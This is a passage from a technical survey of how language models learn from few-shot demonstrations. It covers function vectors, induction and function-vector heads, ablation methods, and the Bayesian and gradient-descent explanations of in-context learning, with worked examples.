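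Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing with a simpler method. They put an unrelated query such as "Plum →" after the demonstrations and recorded the activations at the arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the real query without demonstrations and replaced the activations at its arrow with the recorded ones. The recorded vector came from a different query, so it could not contain the answer. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the query alone reached 10–20%.

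Hendel and colleagues also tested the model when the vector and the prompt's demonstrations indicated different tasks. The demonstrations showed a letter followed by the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from prompts that turned letters into capitals. The model produced the capital 77% of the time, so it mostly followed the vector. Both studies used simple tasks with short answers, and a vector can only trigger what the weights can already compute. The studies are therefore better evidence about task recognition than about task learning.

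A function vector also carries the format of the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues found that vectors still worked across 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested larger changes and found that vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonym and translation demonstrations and ended with "salty →". An antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made an opening bracket more likely.

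They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format. A vector built from those heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. In all four models tested, none of the top five heads chosen this way was among the top five function-vector heads. So the models represent "opposite" in a form that changes little with format, but the heads with the strongest effect on the answer depend on format. This may contribute to the format sensitivity described in the previous section, though the experiment did not test that.

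### How the examples add up

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea on language models, mainly the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. For each demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and recorded the function vector that remained. They then fitted the vector v of the whole prompt as a weighted sum of these single-example vectors:

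v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights w depend only on a demonstration's position in the prompt and are the same for every prompt in a batch. The fitted vector was close to the true one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting the fitted vector into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the true vector's effect. Most tests used 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations, and a check with 20 on two tasks gave similar results.

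On ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads gave more attention to later demonstrations. This would make the vector depend on the order of the demonstrations, and it fits the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. With ten demonstrations, allowing information to pass between the examples moved some attention back to the earlier ones.

The researchers also built prompts in which two out of every three demonstrations were ambiguous. If the task is to put words in capitals, "NASA → NASA" could also be copying, while "cat → CAT" could not. The heads gave more attention to the unambiguous demonstrations. To find out why, the researchers swapped the keys, the part of a token's activations that a head matches against when it assigns attention. Giving ambiguous demonstrations the keys of unambiguous ones removed the preference. The preference was stronger when later demonstrations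 could draw on earlier ones, so the model uses the examples jointly to determine which to rely on, even though their contributions then add up almost linearly.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Induction heads and function vectors are two proposed explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every attention head on both induction and function-vector behaviour, then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with those that scored highest on one or the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over the tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations.

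Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in seven models none did. But a typical function-vector head still scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads, so the researchers repeated the removals, each time sparing heads in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

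By contrast, in models with more than 345 million weights, the loss difference between early and late tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though this gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had used this loss measure, so much of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". Induction heads help a model predict later text from earlier text, while few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function-vector heads.

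Induction heads and function-vector heads are also related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads formed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help function-vector heads form, an effect that removing heads from the finished model could not detect.

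The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard 3-billion-weight model, another began shallow and grew during training by duplicating existing layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy in all three, but removing large shares of induction heads reduced accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Most of the grown model's strongest induction heads were copies of two heads that had formed before the first duplication.

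### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads behind task recognition and task learning, the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. Each token has a direction in activation space, and moving the final activations in that direction makes the token more probable as the next one. The directions of the label words together span a small region of the space. A head's recognition score is the size of the part of its output inside this region. Its learning score measures how strongly that part favours the correct label over the others. A head that promotes "Positive" and "Negative" equally would score high on recognition and zero on learning.

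The experiments used models with 3 to 34 billion weights on classification tasks with eight demonstrations. The two scores identified largely different heads, and induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning. We would expect this from the film-review example, since an induction head at the final colon promotes whichever labels it finds. The learning heads attended more to the query, which a model has to read to choose between labels.

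"Recognition" here means only finding the set of labels, so some of what these researchers call learning would count as recognition in the wider sense used earlier.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some heads that respond to the demonstrations push the model away from the correct answer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labelled A or B and asked for the label of a fifth pair. The rule was either a comparison, such as A when the two numbers add up to more than 7, or depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number. Wang kept the fifth pair fixed, changed the demonstrated rule, and measured whether each head moved the answer towards the rule (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller").

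On 500 new prompts per setting, switching off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task family, while switching off the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on comparison rules, removing either group clearly changed how strongly the model favoured the correct label, but removing both changed it by almost nothing because their effects almost exactly offset each other. Removing both groups together would therefore have made these heads appear to do nothing.

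The heads' roles depend on the task, since the cancellers from the comparison rules in that model supported correct answers on antonyms. The models scored only 54.6% to 60.8% on the rule tasks, where chance is 50%, so the results may not carry over to tasks that a model does well. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, and the overlap between the two selections is unknown.

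### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced a circuit for a task that training text is unlikely to contain. In a prompt such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", every answer is one too high. All six models they tried could continue the pattern with 7, and they improved with more demonstrations. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight. To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on off-by-one and ordinary sums, then copied activations from the ordinary run into the other, one connection at a time, and recorded which copies turned the answer back into 6. Three groups of heads stood out. The researchers interpret them as follows:

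1. At each demonstrated answer, such as the 3 in "1+1=3", one group attends to the equals sign just before it, where the model has already computed an ordinary answer of 2. The group registers the discrepancy.
2. At the last equals sign, a second group attends to the demonstrated answers, collects the discrepancy and writes "add one" into the activations.
3. In the last two layers, a third group combines this with the ordinary sum to produce the final answer.

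The first two groups are arranged like the two heads of an induction circuit, except that the circuit carries an operation forward instead of a token. The researchers call this function induction. Each head in the second group supplies part of the operation; for instance, one promotes the next number up, while another suppresses the number below.

When the researchers disabled six heads of the second group, accuracy on off-by-one sums with 16 demonstrations fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads had little effect. The same mechanism contributed to base-8 addition, to a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and to multiple-choice questions with shifted answers. The researchers found similar circuits in three other models, though the signals in one were weaker.

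This supports the composition hypothesis, since addition and adding one are both familiar operations. In Llama 2 7B, the heads were in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues had found their function-vector heads in that model before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads are a type of function-vector head that operates only when a task has a second step.

### Demonstrations that help a model use what it has represented

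In the experiments so far, demonstrations supply a task. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that demonstrations can also make a model use information it has already extracted from its prompt. They assigned a fruit to each point on a grid, typically four by four, and gave the model a list of the fruits visited on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. They then gave a few pairs such as "lime, fig", in which the second fruit was two steps to the right of the first, and asked for the partner of another fruit. To answer, the model has to work out the layout from the walk.

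Models do badly when given this problem alone. Matsutani and colleagues added demonstrations, each a solved problem with its own walk, pairs and answer, and with the fruits in different places. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, though the gains shrank as the number of demonstrations approached 32. Demonstrations helped even when their grids had a different shape from the query's.

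The researchers then tested whether the demonstrations gave the model a better map of the grid. They trained a linear probe, a small program that turns each fruit's activations z into a few coordinates, two for most grids. The probe estimates the probability that fruits u and v are neighbours as

σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

where z_u and z_v are the coordinates, β is a fitted constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fruits that lie close together on the probe's map count as neighbours. The probe recovered the grid equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the map had not improved.

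Demonstrations changed the map's location in the activations. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations could not read the map from prompts without them. Demonstrations shifted the fruits' activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the plane that held the map, and changed the plane itself.

To test whether the model used the map, the researchers removed the part of each fruit's activations that lay in the map's plane, trained a new probe to find whatever remained of the map, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they erased a random plane of the same size. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations. With demonstrations, the heads in the middle and later layers also shifted attention from the example pairs towards the walk.

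The models represented the grid with or without solved problems in the prompt, but relied on it more when they had seen some. The erasure experiment does not prove that moving the map caused the greater reliance, because it removed the map rather than its shift. The researchers also note that demonstrations helped in other ways, such as letting a model rule out candidates.

More demonstrations also improved results on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on choosing actions on unfamiliar websites, and on finding legal moves in the board game Othello. The demonstrations came from different puzzles, websites and board positions than the queries. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the same internal change occurred. The researchers also scored the ARC puzzles leniently, counting correct cells because the models seldom solved a whole puzzle. Simply copying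 the input grid would score 51% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What removing a head can prove

Removing attention heads gives the clearest results when the experiment has a control and the model fails in a specific way. Ye and colleagues found that removing six heads stopped the model from doing off-by-one addition but not ordinary addition, while removing random heads made little difference. This establishes that the model needed those six heads for that task and prompt. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) applies the same kind of control to induction heads by also removing an equal number of random heads.

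A researcher who "removes" a head must replace its output with something else, and the choice of replacement can reverse the result. The table shows Han-yu Wang's results for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model on divisibility rules, where the intact model scored 54.6%.

| Heads removed | Output set to zero | Output set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Cancellers | 58.2 | 56.4 |
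| Both | 38.6 | 67.4 |

Setting the writer heads' output to zero made the model much worse, while setting it to its average made the model better. Later layers may never normally receive a zero, so some of the damage could come from that disruption. The average keeps the part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt and removes only the part that varies. Ye and colleagues used a third method, replacing the head's output with its output on ordinary sums, which may give the model evidence for ordinary addition as well as removing the extra step.

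Removing a head can have little effect even if the head is important, because other heads can compensate for it or because supporting and opposing heads can cancel out. A large effect does not show what the head computes, since the head might carry the task or supply something that every task needs. Inserting a function vector tests whether the signal is enough to trigger the task, but the model may normally rely on a different signal. Combining removal with insertion, as Ye and colleagues did, makes a stronger case than using either alone.

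Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 100 billion weights, on tasks with very short answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, cites calls for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. Researchers have reproduced the main result on function vectors in many models, but they have much less evidence about few-shot prompts that require several steps of reasoning.

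## Bayesian inference and learned algorithms as explanations

Circuit experiments show which parts of a model use demonstrations. Researchers have proposed two main explanations of what those parts compute. On the Bayesian account, the model infers which task from its training probably produced the prompt. On the gradient-descent account, the forward pass runs a learning algorithm, with the demonstrations as its training data. The main evidence for both comes from small networks trained on artificial data, and researchers still disagree about how far either applies to large language models.

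### Inferring the task behind a prompt

The Bayesian account starts from a model's training text. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer early on that the text is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call such a hidden property of a document its concept, and argue that models infer concepts from few-shot prompts in the same way. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". The prompt doesn't read like a real biography, but its pattern of names followed by nationalities suggests one, which makes "Polish" the probable next word.

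In symbols, with c standing for a concept:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt), summed over all concepts c

The model averages the concepts' predictions, weighting each concept's prediction by how probable the concept is given the prompt. The weights follow Bayes' rule, as they did for the ideal learner described earlier. A concept's weight is proportional to its prior, which reflects how common it was in pretraining, times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

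In the example of film reviews with flipped labels, suppose that only the ordinary rule and the flipped rule are possible. The flipped rule has a prior of 0.01, because reviews that call praise "Negative" are rare. Under either rule, a label follows the rule 75% of the time, so a flipped demonstration is three times as likely under the flipped rule (0.75 against 0.25). The odds on the flipped rule start at 1 to 99 and triple with each flipped demonstration. They are 81 to 99 after four and 243 to 99 after five, so the flipped rule becomes more likely than not at the fifth.

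| Flipped demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the flipped rule | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

After five demonstrations, the averaging formula gives a new complaint the label "Positive" with probability 0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.25, or about 0.61. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model instead uses only the most probable concept. In that case, the probability of "Positive" would jump from 0.25 to 0.75 at the fifth demonstration.

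Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference works in a simplified setting. A hidden Markov model generates each document by moving between hidden states and emitting tokens, and the document's concept sets the probabilities of the moves. They assume that the language model has learned the distribution of these documents perfectly. A few-shot prompt is still unlikely under that distribution, since "German" seldom comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi". As the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the model's answers become the best possible, provided that each demonstration reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between demonstrations obscure. Longer demonstrations reveal more, and both the inputs and the labels contribute.

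They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of such documents, covering five concepts. With 64 demonstrations, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, reached 96%, so this form of in-context learning doesn't depend on the transformer design. It disappeared when the training documents all shared one concept or when their transitions were random.

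Prompts built from five concepts that were absent from training also failed. The proof assumes that the demonstrated concept was among those in pretraining, so Xie and colleagues mainly explain task recognition. They suggest that a model might handle a new concept that combines familiar parts, which is close to the composition hypothesis described earlier. Their theory also doesn't explain why reordering the same four demonstrations changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

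### The shape of the learning curve

The Bayesian account predicts that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the number of demonstrations grows. In the film-review example, the log odds on the flipped rule, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), start at −4.6 and rise by 1.1 with every demonstration. Converting this steady rise back into probabilities gives a curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 1.

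Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on language models with a formula for the log odds after N demonstrations:

log odds = b + γN^(1 − α)

The constant b stands for the prior, and γ for the strength of the evidence. The exponent contains a discount, α, between 0 and 1, which makes each further demonstration count for less. An ideal reasoner with independent examples would have α = 0. The discount accounts for earlier findings that predictions improve more slowly than this as a prompt grows. With b = −4.6 and γ = 1.1, the flipped rule overtakes the ordinary one at the fifth demonstration if α is 0, and at the eighteenth if α is 0.5.

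The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and up to 128 demonstrations. In one task, the prompt contained sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the three labels swapped. On held-out data, the probability Llama gave the swapped label had a correlation of 0.96 with the formula's prediction. In five other tasks, each demonstration answered "Yes" or "No" to a statement as a particular character would, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and the average correlation was 0.98. Llama needed far more demonstrations for the swapped labels than for the characters.

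The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations to push it towards or away from the demonstrated behaviour. They treated steering as a change in the prior, which adds a term to the formula proportional to the steering strength. This term shifts the S-shaped curve left or right without changing the effect of the demonstrations. The formula predicted the number of demonstrations at which the new behaviour would take over, with a correlation of 0.97 on Llama and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-7B. It broke down under very strong steering, where the answers drifted towards chance. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same formula but needed only a few demonstrations to take on a character.

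These fits are close, but they are weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than the correlations suggest. The formula has four adjustable numbers for each task, and the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts. The held-out data came from the same tasks at other steering strengths. Language models also turn scores into probabilities with softmax, so a steadily growing gap between two scores produces an S-shaped curve whatever its cause. The discount α also departs from Bayes' rule for independent examples.

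### Testing models against Bayes' rule

A stricter test checks the condition, described earlier, that a Bayesian's predictions should stay the same on average after it fills in missing observations itself, because invented data contain no new information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* applies this test to models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4.

Most models passed the test when they generated 25 more coin flips after seeing 50 real ones, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. When the data were 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

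A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin should also shrink at a known rate as flips accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the right rate and also did best on the coin-flip tests. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse.

The results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models but not an approximate version, since the researchers expected small errors to build up over long runs of invented data and so kept the runs short. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

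In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model infers a hidden structure or only copies earlier transitions with induction heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks among 16 nouns arranged in either a four-by-four grid or a ring, where each word was followed by one of its neighbours. They mixed stretches of both walks in a single prompt and examined the model's activations.

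With equal shares of grid and ring, they found a map of each layout in the activations, in perpendicular directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. The model also needed more evidence to commit to the grid, which has 24 links to the ring's 16, as if it started with a bias towards the simpler structure. When they inserted late-layer activations from a run on one layout into a run on the other, the predictions switched almost completely to the first layout. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies in parallel.

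Some of this evidence is weak. Their measure of how well the activations match the ring should fall as the match improves, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew. The copying experiment is also ambiguous. It raised predictions of links that never occurred in the receiving prompt, but the donor prompt was a long walk on the other layout that probably included those links, so the copied activations may have carried an answer that induction heads had already found. The researchers cite a 2026 analysis in which Arditi argues that induction heads alone explain behaviour on this kind of task.

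### A learning algorithm inside the forward pass

The gradient-descent account grew out of different experiments, in which researchers trained small transformers only on regression problems. Each training sequence listed pairs of x and y linked by a rule such as y = wx, sometimes with noise, and ended with an x whose y was missing. Because w changed between sequences, the network could not memorize it and had to infer it from the pairs. Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues, both in 2022, found that the trained networks made much the same predictions as standard regression methods.

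One such method is gradient descent, which is also how developers train neural networks. It starts with a guess for w, measures which direction would reduce the error fastest, and takes a step that way. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, set out why a single attention head can carry out one such step:

1. The error on the demonstrations is L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².
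2. Its slope is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At a starting guess of w = 0, this equals −Σ yᵢxᵢ.
3. A step of size η against the slope gives the new weight w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ.
4. The prediction for a query x is w₁x, which equals Σ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢx).
5. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying its key by the query's vector, and adds up the tokens' values in proportion to the scores. If the key is xᵢ, the query vector is x and the value is ηyᵢ, the head's output is Σ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢx), exactly the prediction in step 4.

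For example, let the demonstrations be 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query 3 and the step size 0.2. Gradient descent gives a weight of 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2 and a prediction of 2 × 3 = 6. The attention head gets there without computing the weight:

| Demonstration | Score (key × query) | Value (0.2 × y) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
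| Sum | | | 6 |

The weight w exists only implicitly, in the activations. Gradient descent on w is not fine-tuning, because the transformer's own weights stay frozen. The derivation requires linear attention, a simplified form that skips the softmax step, since ordinary attention would turn the scores 3 and 6 into proportions that add up to one.

A step size of 0.2 works perfectly for these two pairs. With a third pair, 3 → 6, the same step would give a weight of 5.6 and a prediction of 16.8 for the query 3. A trained network must therefore use the step size that works best on average. Mahankali and colleagues proved that when the inputs come from a standard bell curve, the best single layer of linear attention performs exactly one step of gradient descent, with a step size that depends on the number of pairs and the noise. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the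 best layer rescales them first. When the true relation between x and y is not a straight line, the best layer still takes one step towards fitting a straight line, because it can't do anything more elaborate.

Training leads networks to this solution. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained one layer of linear attention on problems with ten inputs and ten demonstrations. Its errors were identical to those of one gradient step, and its predictions were almost the same, even on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. (The researchers average the error over the demonstrations instead of adding it up, which would make the step size in the example 0.4.) Networks with more layers matched several steps, and some improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the shape of the error curve. The researchers suggest that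 induction heads could be a special case of the same process. They expect their findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

### Where the accounts agree

In regression, the Bayesian account and the gradient-descent account can lead to the same answer. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner expects w to lie near zero, with a variance of 1, and expects the outputs to contain noise with the same variance. The best estimate is then the one from a method called ridge regression, which for a single input is

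w = Σ yᵢxᵢ ÷ (Σ xᵢ² + noise variance)

For the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, this gives a slope of 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, and a prediction of 5 for the query 3. As the expected noise shrinks to zero, the prediction approaches 6. Gradient descent also approaches 6 if it takes enough small steps. If it stops early, its prediction falls between its starting prediction and 6.

A single layer of linear attention cannot compute ridge regression, because with several inputs this requires inverting a matrix. Larger networks can get closer. Akyürek and colleagues found that on regression problems, small transformers behaved like gradient descent, while bigger ones behaved like the best Bayesian predictor. In such cases, the Bayesian account describes which answer the network gives, and the algorithm describes how the network might compute it.

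### Do pretrained language models run gradient descent?

A transformer trained on regression problems can run gradient descent, but one trained on ordinary text may not. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the earlier experiments mostly support only the claim about regression training. The networks in those experiments were trained on sequences with the same form as the test, a list of pairs from one task followed by a query, and language models are not trained on such sequences.

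They also point out that real models' answers depend on the order of the examples. Batch gradient descent adds up the examples' contributions, so it gives the same result in any order and cannot describe these models exactly. Neither can exact Bayesian inference over independent examples, as explained earlier. Some kinds of gradient descent process examples one at a time and do depend on order. But when the researchers gave LLaMA 7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders, its outputs varied more with the demonstrations in the prompt than after fine-tuning by those methods.

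In their main experiment, they prompted LLaMA 7B with one to eight demonstrations, fine-tuned copies of it on the same demonstrations, and compared the ten most probable next tokens under the two methods. The tokens from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy on AG News, compared with 69% for 512 examples.

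The comparison does not fully answer von Oswald and colleagues, whose claim concerns a small implicit model inside the transformer. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the value weights in a single layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search the whole network for the part that might act as the implicit model. They also object that the published construction would require over 99.99% of LLaMA's key and query weights to be zero, which is not true of the actual model. This objection is weaker, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the weights need to match, and many different weights can give the same products.

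Dai and colleagues (2023) made a bolder claim, that demonstrations act on a language model much as fine-tuning would. They supported it by showing that the two change the model's internal activations in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and added a baseline, an untrained network that could not learn from its prompt. On changes to the outputs of the attention layers, the untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five tasks. All the scores were low, between 0.04 and 0.18, where 1 means identical directions. On changes to the attention patterns, the trained network did better on three of the five tasks.

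Deutch and colleagues also noted that each layer receives information only from earlier layers during a forward pass, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using errors passed back from later layers. When they changed the fine-tuning so that no information came back from later layers, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. Their results concern only the claim about fine-tuning the whole model, which they stress is different from the claim in the regression experiments.

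There is nonetheless an exact sense in which a prompt acts like a change of weights. After the attention heads in a layer have run, the next part of the layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. Let a be that input without demonstrations and a′ the input with them. Then

Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

If W is the single number 2 and the demonstrations change the input from 1 to 1.5, the output is 3, the same as if the input had stayed at 1 and the weight were 3. Every prompt therefore has an equivalent set of slightly altered weights, and the alteration is just one column of numbers times one row. But this identity holds for any change to the input, helpful or not. It also gives a different ΔW for each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of new weights for all queries. The identity shows that a model can act as if its weights had changed, but not whether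 the change resembles learning.

### Four strategies for one problem

Both accounts assume that a network has one way of using its prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found four ways in the same small two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a table with the probability of every move. The researchers drew a fixed number of chains, K, before training, and every training sequence came from one of them.

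If each chain is the weather in one city, the network has to predict tomorrow's weather from a record of past days without knowing which city the record comes from. It can do so in four ways:

| Strategy | What it takes from the record | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from frequencies | How often each kind of weather occurs | In proportion to those frequencies |
| Generalise from transitions | What has followed today's kind of weather | In proportion to what followed |
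| Memorise, identify by frequencies | How often each kind of weather occurs | Finds the matching city and uses its stored table |
| Memorise, identify by transitions | Which weather follows which | Finds the matching city and uses its stored table |

Identifying a known city takes a shorter record than estimating its weather from scratch, but identification fails for a city not in the training data. The best strategy for a new city is to generalise from the transitions in its record.

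The network always began by generalising from frequencies. When K was small, it then memorised the chains, identifying them at first by frequencies and gradually by transitions. When K was above a first threshold, it instead switched abruptly to generalising from transitions and could then predict chains it had never seen. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between circuits. The generalising circuit takes about the same training time to form at any K, and below the threshold the memorising circuit forms first.

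When K was between the first threshold and a second, higher one, the network generalised at first but began memorising as training continued. This lowered its error on the training chains but made its predictions for new ones poor. Generalisation lasted longer the closer K was to the second threshold, and the researchers infer that it is permanent above that threshold. They attribute the second threshold to a limit on how many tables the network can store and look up.

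They also traced the network's circuits and found that it generalises from transitions with an induction head that averages over all its matches. It memorises with a different circuit, which condenses the whole sequence into a compact representation of the chain and uses it to steer the later layers. They call this representation a task vector, the term Hendel and colleagues used for a similar signal in language models. The two mechanisms from the previous section can therefore appear in one network at different stages of training.

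Gibson and colleagues identified each strategy by comparing the network's predictions with those of ideal Bayesian predictors, one for each row of the table. The memorising predictors consider only the chains from training, while the generalising ones consider any chain that the same random process could have produced. The Bayesian account and the search for algorithms are compatible here, because each strategy has both a Bayesian description and a circuit that carries it out.

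### Training data that produce in-context learning

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same split in three other problems: estimating the contents of an urn from draws, linear regression and classification. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new sequence has 60 red balls and 40 blue. A memorising predictor assigns the sequence to the first urn and gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. A generalising predictor, which allows for urns of any composition, gives it about 60%. In all three problems, the trained transformers' answers were close to those of one of these two kinds of predictor or moved from one to the other.

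Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift from generalising to memorising as a trade-off between error and complexity. Memorising gives a lower error on the training tasks but requires a more complex solution, and the complexity grows with the number of tasks. Networks tend to favour simple solutions early in training, so with many tasks they generalise first. The lower error counts for more as training continues, and eventually the networks memorise. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without access to their weights. It also correctly predicted that the time before generalisation fades grows more than in proportion to the number of tasks.

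The kind of training text matters as well as the number of tasks. Chan and colleagues (2022) attribute in-context learning partly to burstiness, the tendency of words and topics to cluster. A surname may be absent from most documents but occur fifty times in one novel. A network gains much more from using the earlier text of the current document than from storing facts about such a name in its weights. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that in-context learning disappeared when every document shared a single concept, since the earlier part of a document then provides no information that the weights can't.

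These experiments identify conditions that favour in-context learning, but it is hard to tell how those conditions apply to a given language model. The number of tasks in ordinary text is not well defined, and a large model can probably memorise some kinds of task while generalising on others. Shen and colleagues' objection also applies to the Markov-chain, urn and regression studies, because every training sequence in them comes from one task and so already resembles a few-shot prompt.

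### What would separate the accounts in a large model

A prompt for which the two accounts predict different answers would be a better test than accuracy alone, because an S-shaped curve or a correct regression answer fits both. Suppose a model knows "double" and "triple" from training, and its prompt contains 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by the query 4. If the model infers which familiar task applies and allows for some mistaken demonstrations, it should divide its probability between 8 and 12 and give little to 10. If it fits a single implicit weight by gradient descent, that weight should approach 2.5, and the model should favour 10. Adding more tripling pairs should shift probability from 8 to 12 in the first case and gradually raise the favoured answer from 10 towards 12 in the second.

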